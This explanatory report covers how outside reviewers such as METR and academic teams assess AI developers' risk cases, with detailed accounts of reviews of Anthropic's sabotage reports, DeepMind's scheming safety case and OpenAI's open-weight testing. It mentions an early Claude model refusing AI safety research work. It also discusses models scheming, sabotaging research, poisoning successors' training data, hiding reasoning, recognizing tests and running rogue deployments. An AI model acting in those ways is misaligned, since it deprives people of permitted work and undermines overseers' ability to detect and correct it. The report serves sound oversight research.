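# Questioning or overriding: how outside reviewers should treat an AI developer's risk judgments

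## What a risk case is and two ways to review it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the harms that worry their staff have happened too rarely, if ever, for anyone to estimate a rate from past cases. For example, a model might help a small group make a biological weapon, or quietly sabotage the safety work of the company that runs it. Developers therefore explain in writing why they think a model's risk is acceptable, and people outside the company look for faults in the argument. A reviewer who disagrees can either question the developer and leave it to correct its own answer, or work out a separate answer and substitute it for the developer's.

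### What a risk case contains

A risk case is a developer's claim that a model's risk is acceptable, together with the argument and evidence for it. One form is the safety case, which engineers developed in older safety-critical industries. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting.

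The other form, the risk report, is looser and broader. Anthropic began requiring these reports in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy, a Risk Report covers what the models can do, the specific ways they might cause harm ("threat models") and the protections in place. It then assesses the overall risk and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

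In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind claims that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and a working awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. As evidence for the first step, it cites published literature and its own threat modeling. For the second, it cites tests on proxy tasks, which stand in for real ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inability argument. A developer can also argue that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it (a control argument) or that the model is unlikely to attempt it (an alignment argument).

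A threshold for action ties a claim about risk to a decision. If the risk, or a measurable proxy for it, reaches a given level, the developer must take a given action. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if, for example, it observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling. Anthropic thinks a developer should then make a strong argument that, for instance, even attackers backed by a powerful state will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry and says that it cannot commit to following the recommendation alone.

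Risk cases also seem weakest on thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A developer that states no tolerance still implies one through the safeguards it picks, but outsiders then have little to check its judgments against. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Barrett and colleagues had the same problem with the Gemini case. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also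 could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

### Who reviews risk cases today

Outside review matters because a developer that writes its own risk case has a product to sell and a conclusion it would like to reach. Barrett and colleagues name both conflicted incentives and confirmation bias as threats to the quality of the argument. Most existing review, though, happens because developers allow it or publish enough for outsiders to work from.

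METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished material when it reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, including the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies took part in this pilot study. Barrett's team had much less information. Its six members each worked about a day a week for three months, mainly from published documents and with little contact with Google DeepMind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with developers, and NIST, the standards agency that houses it, has counted more than 40 such evaluations. These tests can supply evidence for or against a risk case, but reviewing the case also requires checking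 whether the developer's argument holds together.

Companies have recently promised more outside review. According to Anthropic's policy change log, since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, may request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The Trust had not yet requested a review when The Next Web reported on the company's August 2026 report. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a White House accord whose commitments Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary. Signatories are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would presumably gain from stricter rules, but Basu (2026), a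 reporter with no such stake, also summed up the terms as companies policing themselves in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Legal duties are newer and mostly concern disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can verify their claims. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) found this requirement in no other US AI law at the time. But according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor assesses whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework. A developer could presumably pass that audit even if its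 risk estimate were badly wrong.

For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends a stronger form of review, in which third parties determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies might do this through voluntary arrangements in the shorter run.

### Who forms the judgment and who decides

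Suppose a developer puts the probability of a stated harm at 2%. An outside reviewer of the same model puts the probability of the same event over the same period at 10%. The developer's own policy requires action, perhaps extra safeguards or a delayed release, once the probability reaches 5%.

The two estimates, 2% and 10%, fall on opposite sides of the 5% line, so this disagreement matters more than one between 2% and 4% would. The developer would have to raise its estimate by three percentage points before its policy required action. Splitting the difference may or may not be enough. The ordinary average is 6%, which triggers action. If the two sides think in ratios instead (10% is five times 2%), the midpoint is about 4.5%, which does not.

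Events will probably not settle who was right, either. The developer put the chance of no harm during the period at 98%, and the reviewer put it at 90%, so a period without the harm would favor the developer's figure by only 1.09 to 1. If the harm occurs, it will favor the reviewer's figure by five to one, but by then the review will have failed in its purpose.

The example uses numbers to make the disagreement easy to see, but developers don't usually supply them, and real disputes are seldom as clear. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by two of its 2025 models was "very low but not negligible". It is hard to say how far a reviewer would have to disagree with that claim before anyone had to act.

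What the reviewer can do about the 2% depends on who forms the judgment about the risk and who makes the final decision about what to do. The words "questioning" and "overriding" blur these two questions because they suggest a single scale from gentle to forceful. Even inside a company, it is not always clear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't specify who has the last word, or a veto, on steps such as pausing development. Combining the possible answers to the two questions gives four arrangements.

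| | The developer has the final decision | The reviewer has the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer tests the developer's judgment** | Questions without power. Example: METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research | Questions backed by power to refuse approval. Example: Anthropic's proposal for third parties that determine whether a developer's safety argument is adequate |
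| **The reviewer forms its own judgment** | A published independent judgment without power. Example: METR's assessment of risks from internal AI agents at four companies | A binding substitute judgment. Hypothetical example: a regulator whose 10% replaces the developer's 2% |

A reviewer who can question the developer's risk estimate but not override it asks how the developer arrived at 2%, which tests it relied on and which routes to harm it left out. The developer may answer every question and keep its estimate at 2%. If the reviewer publishes its own estimate of 10%, customers, employees and legislators can cite that number instead. This may be uncomfortable for the company, but the release still goes ahead under the developer's figure.

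A reviewer with the power to refuse approval can change the decision without supplying a new estimate. If the developer's argument for an estimate of 2% doesn't hold up, the reviewer can withhold approval until the developer brings a better argument, without having to believe in 10% or any other number. Any eventual approval still rests on the developer's own estimate. A reviewer can fault an argument and still accept its conclusion. METR judged Anthropic's February evidence on automated research inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

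A reviewer overrides a developer in the strict sense only when the reviewer's judgment replaces the developer's and is binding. The reviewer's 10% then replaces the developer's 2%, the 5% rule applies to the 10%, and the developer must act even if it is not persuaded. A legal power to block a model is not necessarily a power to override, because an official may block a release after finding the developer's argument poor or after reaching a separate estimate.

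The boundaries are less sharp in practice than in the table. Barrett and colleagues did independent analysis when they drew up their own account of how an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm, but they used it to test whether Google DeepMind's account was complete. An assessor's level of access doesn't determine the kind of review either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that company heads have committed to hosting outside assessors with access like that of employees. These assessors could question the company's risk case or make their own estimate. GovAI also examines what happens when they raise an alarm, as one of several design questions.

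### Ownership, adoption, blind spots and accountability

Judging whether one kind of review works better than another requires criteria. Four matter here, and they can conflict.

A developer owns a judgment when the judgment and the reasons for it are its own, and it regards them that way. A company may sincerely call a figure its own after copying it from a reviewer, so asking the staff is a weak test of ownership, and the company's next risk case is a better one. The evidence would favor questioning if developers who had corrected their own cases applied the better reasoning to the next model unprompted and could defend it to a new critic, while developers whom a reviewer had overridden repeated the old mistake. If overridden developers learned just as much, the argument from ownership would lose most of its force.

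Adoption is how far the developer's judgment or conduct changes after a review. Experimenters who study advice express the change in an estimate as a single fraction, the weight of advice. Adoption by a company is harder to measure, but its signs include a revised report, an added safeguard or a launch delayed by a month. A developer that rewrites its risk report but ships the same model on the same day has changed little beyond its wording. To compare the two kinds of review, one would take disagreements of similar size and see which kind changed conduct more. A binding decision changes conduct by definition, which biases the comparison toward overriding, so one would also want to know how the company behaves on matters the decision did not cover. Adoption is worth having only if the reviewer is nearer the truth than the developer. A developer gains nothing by moving its risk estimate from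 2% to 10% because of a mistaken reviewer.

Most of the experimental evidence on whether people adopt someone else's estimate comes from individuals who estimate small quantities for small stakes. Many people contribute to a company's risk estimate, some of them with a launch date to meet, and raising it from 2% to 6% may cost the company real money. We can learn from experiments how a person treats someone else's number, but we need company records to learn whether a company then acts on it.

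A blind spot is a relevant risk or error that a given kind of review tends to miss. Counting the faults that reviewers found cannot reveal blind spots, because a short list may mean that the case is sound or that the reviewers searched poorly. Comparing the two kinds of review therefore requires a list of errors identified independently, such as flaws that experimenters planted in a risk case or problems that came to light after release. The better kind catches more of these errors without raising many more false alarms. Suppose the developer's 2% estimate leaves out an entire route to harm. A reviewer who checks only the steps in the developer's argument might miss it. A reviewer who assesses the risk from scratch might find it but miss a defect in a test that only a close reading of the developer's evidence would expose.

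Accountability requires that someone can demand a decision-maker's reasons and that the decision-maker faces consequences. Under California's law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. An overriding reviewer would need to answer for its decisions too. If its 10% estimate is wrong, it may keep a safe and useful model off the market for months. The two kinds of review can be compared by what follows a bad outcome, whether a harm or a damaging false alarm. One kind does better if an outsider can then name the person or body that made the decision, obtain the reasons given at the time, and see that the decision-maker faced consequences for the mistake. It does worse if the developer can defend itself by citing the reviewer's approval and the reviewer can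 do the same by citing the developer's estimate.

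## How reviewers question a developer's own risk case

METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report from August 20 to October 28, 2025, and published its verdict with an account of the process. Its staff read the full report, asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions behind it, asked for more detail on some of the answers, interviewed an employee, and graded their objections by severity. Anthropic revised the report during the review. Later reviews reused parts of this procedure, but the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had to work without most of it.

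### Access to the full case

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Anthropic's deployed models as practice for obligations the company might later place on itself. The report examines whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It covers nine routes to that outcome, including a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Three general claims support the argument across the routes: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Doubt about any of these claims can therefore weaken the case on several routes.

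Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report alongside the version it planned to publish. METR also received a draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behavior, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its capability thresholds. The team could ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

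Because METR had both versions, it could tell the public what kind of material was missing and whether the omissions mattered. It found them small and reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarize some hidden information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. The final report discloses that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in effective training compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, but it does not include the figure.

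This access came with a nondisclosure agreement, under which Anthropic read METR's review before publication. According to METR, both sides understood this as a check for leaks, and Anthropic changed nothing. For two reviews in 2026, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, but it let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed a veto. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the veto as part of the pilot stage and says METR hopes to keep only a check for sensitive information.

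### Checking the assumptions

A risk case depends on many facts that the developer knows and the reviewer doesn't. METR put the facts it considered most important into an "assurance checklist" of statements that Anthropic had to confirm or decline to confirm, each with a brief explanation. One statement was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently lower its scores on the relevant capabilities. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. A third was that Anthropic hadn't withheld anything researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

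A checklist makes the developer confirm specific statements that could turn out to be wrong, whereas a vague answer to an open question like "tell us about your training" is hard to call false later. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew better could object. The answers remain confidential.

After reading them, METR asked for more detail in five areas. It wanted to know:

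- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring;
- what it had seen of a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and what it had done about it;
- how it had calculated the growth in effective compute between models;
- how far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning;
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

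The question about training pressure led to the clearest correction. Models like Opus 4 write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. If training rewards or penalizes the text, it may become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic answered on the checklist that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised sections of the report.

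METR had no competing estimate of the training pressure. It asked a question, and Anthropic checked its own records and corrected its answer. There are signs that the correction also affected later work. METR had recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and found it promising that the company had suggested steps toward this for future models. Anthropic also described how it had dealt with the issue in the public documentation for a later model. Still, this is one correction by a company that had volunteered for the review, and it did not change the company's main conclusion.

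The other answers were harder to test. Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in compute, but METR could not verify the figures directly. Anthropic also said it had received no reports of sabotage-related noncompliance with its safety policy. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of recorded model behavior, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided that the behaviors differed too much from the ones Anthropic was monitoring for.

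As a further check, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers.

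A single employee interview is weak evidence that a developer's answers are true. If one in five knowledgeable employees were aware of a false answer and would mention it, one randomly chosen interviewee would fail to reveal the problem 80% of the time, while ten would all fail to do so about 11% of the time. These figures assume random selection, but volunteers who answer a company's open call aren't a random sample. One interview therefore gives little reassurance except about blatant misstatements that anyone in the field would have noticed.

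### Grading the objections and revising the case

For each major claim in the report, METR judged whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and fully, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR then graded each issue it raised by how much it mattered to the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion. A critical issue is likely to change it.

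Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as one sign that the model's abilities were limited. METR replied that this was barely any evidence about performance on complex tasks, and graded the issue as minor. A significant issue was that Anthropic had rated the complexity of the sabotage needed for several routes to catastrophe without explaining how it arrived at the ratings. Much of the case rests on the model's weakness at complex tasks, so a wrong rating could matter a lot.

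An earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR notes that some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 disappeared in two months. The counts don't show why. An issue can disappear because the developer repaired its reasoning, supplied a missing fact or made a weaker claim, or because it persuaded the reviewer that the objection was mistaken.

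METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about Opus 4 and 4.1, but only "mostly" agreed that the models could not hide their reasoning on complex tasks and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Its main worry was that some misaligned reasoning (reasoning toward aims the developer did not intend) might not have become obvious in Anthropic's tests. This worry slightly lowered its confidence in the conclusion.

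The March 2026 review is better documented, so it is easier to see what revision accomplished. METR received a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on February 11 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions and recommended that readers use the first because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

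The revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. For one of the significant issues, METR had asked Anthropic to specify which capabilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as testable claims. In its second review, METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. In both reviews, METR concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

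METR asked more than two dozen questions and marked some issues as resolved by private correspondence, without any change to the report. Anthropic had reported, for example, that Opus 4.6 was less inclined than earlier models to refuse work on AI safety research. METR asked why and dropped the issue after receiving an explanation. Readers know that METR was satisfied, but they can't judge the explanation for themselves. Anthropic's disclosures could also raise new doubts. It disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the report's other experiments.

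Comparing the two sabotage reports gives some evidence on ownership, and it is not encouraging on one important point. In October 2025, METR objected that Anthropic was too confident that its tests had not been distorted by the model recognizing them as tests. In March 2026, the same problem was central to METR's main disagreement. Anthropic had also left out a condition that its 2025 report had included, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but the revised version still lacked it. But a model's ability to recognize tests is a hard research problem, and Opus 4.6 was a different model, so I would expect some criticisms to recur even at a company that took them seriously.

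On October 20, 2026, METR published a lighter review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. By then, Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A developer's higher risk estimate doesn't automatically lead to a deeper review. In two further publications on November 5, METR relied more on its own judgments.

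### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence for it

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) explains why METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not the evidence for it.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily take over the work of its entry-level researchers. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it inferred that the risk from automated research of any kind was low. The model had already maxed out most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

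The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who thought it was one in a thousand. METR also thought the wording might have nudged people toward low answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling a capability threshold in or out, and they saw a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

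Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic applied strong pressure. But if a company rechecks only the worrying answers, its corrections can only make the result look safer.

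A second round of questions revealed an error that the first had missed. In its March review, METR wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. During the May review, Anthropic disclosed that one of them had never directly answered the question; the company had counted the missing response as negative. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the issue, along with a minor one, from an updated version of its review.

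METR also objected to the argument itself, because it thought ruling out full automation was not enough to rule out the danger. AI might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction, and METR thought this could speed up AI progress enormously.

METR still accepted the conclusion, because it had evidence that Anthropic's report did not contain. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic.

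One verdict is therefore about whether the risk is low, given everything the reviewer knows, and the other is about whether the developer's argument shows that it is low. Suppose again that a developer puts a risk at 2%, but its evidence shows only that the risk is below 50%. A reviewer with better evidence could accept the 2% estimate and still reject the argument.

Keeping METR's agreement separate from its criticism matters most for the next model. Evidence from months of public use comes only after release, so it could not have justified releasing Opus 4.6 and won't be available when its successor is due. Anthropic might reasonably have used the same survey again if METR had published only its agreement, while publishing only the criticism might have led readers to conclude that METR considered the model dangerous.

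The distinction also affects how to read the severity grades, because a review can find no critical issues even when the developer's case is inadequate. METR graded none of its objections as critical, but it says that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic could not supply enough.

### Reviewing a case from published documents

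Barrett and colleagues had almost none of the access METR had when they reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind clarified the case's main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

After reading the case separately, the reviewers examined it as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. Two of them each took one branch, went through every step and then criticized the other's work. They recorded their objections as defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step in a risk case if left unresolved.

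The first defeater Barrett and colleagues list concerns the headline claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The supporting argument covers only severe harm through scheming in a particular internal setting, so it doesn't address harm that a misaligned model might cause without scheming. The reviewers recommended that Google DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments covering the other ways harm could occur. An objection in this form shows the developer which step is flawed and how to fix it.

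Google DeepMind had already identified half of the 20 defeaters on the list. It had noted, for example, that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. The company still expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risk from these doubts nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

The team also built three counter-cases, which are full arguments, with their own evidence, for why a risk case fails to justify its conclusion. One challenged Google DeepMind's use of test results. The company had run eleven tests of the model's awareness of its own situation. According to Barrett and colleagues, nine of these tested essentially the same ability, noticing that a task required a change to a configuration file, so they counted only about three distinct tests.

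Repeated failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the tests are independent. A model that has the ability but fails any given test half the time for unrelated reasons would fail eleven independent tests in a row about once in 2,000 attempts, but three in a row once in eight. The counter-case argued only that the results were too weak to rule out Gemini 2.5 Pro causing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for narrow claims about how the model performed on the tests, and weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use.

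The published case did not describe the full system around the model, so the reviewers, working from outside, spent time writing their own description, which had eleven components. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Their paper is a single response to a published document, so it doesn't show whether Google DeepMind would have corrected its case after several rounds of questions.

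METR had access to facts that appeared in no public document, such as the history of training pressure on Opus 4. Barrett's team could not have found an error that depended on such facts. But anyone can compare the team's defeaters with Google DeepMind's published argument and judge whether they are fair, while METR's readers have to trust its account of material they can't see.

### Reviewing a developer's methods

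A reviewer can also question how a developer tests for a danger without judging the danger itself. OpenAI arranged a review of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Because someone could retrain such a model to do harm, OpenAI retrained a copy itself to see whether the copy could reach the "High" level of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Repeating this work would have taken so many resources that OpenAI invited outsiders to examine it instead.

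METR (2025) was one of the reviewers, along with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned the testing, related to catastrophic risk and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight, probably because METR considered one of the urgent requests only partly met. OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations for drawing out the model's full abilities, but only two of six for additional tests. These numbers are small, and the adoption rate may make the process look better than it was, because OpenAI's limits had already excluded anything slow or difficult.

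Across all the reviewers, OpenAI reported 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labeled highly urgent. It published its reasons for refusing the other three urgent ones. The table lists those three and examples of the recommendations it adopted. ProtocolQA, which appears there twice, tests whether a model can find and fix errors in laboratory procedures.

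| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Adopted. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores and retested the models |
| Separate refusals from a lack of ability | Adopted. OpenAI reported refusals separately from other failures |
| State what resources a poorly funded attacker would have | Adopted. OpenAI added its assumptions to the research paper |
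| Let the model make several attempts and use the best one in all tests | Refused. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain |
| Remove ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | Refused. The test gave a unique safety signal, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
| Measure how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse to answer | Refused. Closed models had refused almost none of the harmless substitute tasks, so the comparison would show little |

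OpenAI doesn't say which reviewer made each refused recommendation. They probably didn't come from METR, since METR considered all six of its urgent requests at least partly met.

METR's partly met request, arguably its most important, was for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a rating might depend on that one test. OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA added but said it made its decisions through a holistic process. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

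METR's draft account of this exchange mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR did so, disclosed the edit, and said its conclusions had not changed. OpenAI had improved its experiment in response to the reviewers' questions, but outsiders still could not see what result would have led OpenAI to rate the model as High.

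## How reviewers form and impose their own judgment

A reviewer who forms an independent judgment starts by examining the risk itself rather than the developer's argument about it. Only a law or contract can make the reviewer's conclusion binding, however good the analysis is.

### The steps of an independent judgment

Reviewers first choose which question to ask. Developers often write risk cases about particular models, so a reviewer who stays within the case may never ask about the company as a whole. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise so that it could be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

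Reviewers next gather evidence. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones. It sorted the results into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them).

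The reviewer then makes an estimate, with a range to show how wrong it might be. METR gave its answer in words, but the reason for a range is clearer with numbers. If the reviewer's 10% in the running example has a range of 6% to 15%, the whole range lies above the 5% at which the developer's policy requires action. If the range is 1% to 30%, the developer still has a reason to doubt its own estimate of 2%, but the reviewer can't rule out that the developer was right.

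Finally, the reviewer publishes its conclusion. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which unpublished facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had other kinds of influence. Until they approved those disclosures, any of them could have left the pilot without the public knowing. If the companies with the worst findings are the most likely to leave, a judgment of this kind will make the industry look safer than it is. Companies could also redact or anonymize facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims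 that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### Anthropic's research speed, August to November 2026

In the second half of 2026, METR used both questioning and independent judgment to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company had published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering February to July. rud.is noted that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently than before, because the models had maxed out its best task-based tests. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production software, and that AI had sped up research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace.

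A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that the version in force since July 2026 takes as its baseline the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

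The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a true factor above two plausible. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

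METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes metrics from the main stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up from AI, and forecasts for a future model.

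The analysis was independent, but most of its data came from the developer. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

#### The review of the August report

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR questioned Anthropic's case. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

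The reviewers used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may have been literally correct, but nobody can measure research speed precisely enough for a difference of 0.03 to mean anything. METR could make this objection without producing a rival estimate. It could also agree about the risk and still criticize how Anthropic had presented it, just as METR (2026) accepted the February report's conclusion but not its evidence.

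#### The separate estimate

METR wrote the review as part of a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, from all causes, than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. For example, an increase from 10 points a year to 19 would give a ratio of 1.9.

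| METR's calculation or judgment | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment about well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models, and that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams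 Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to more complex work.

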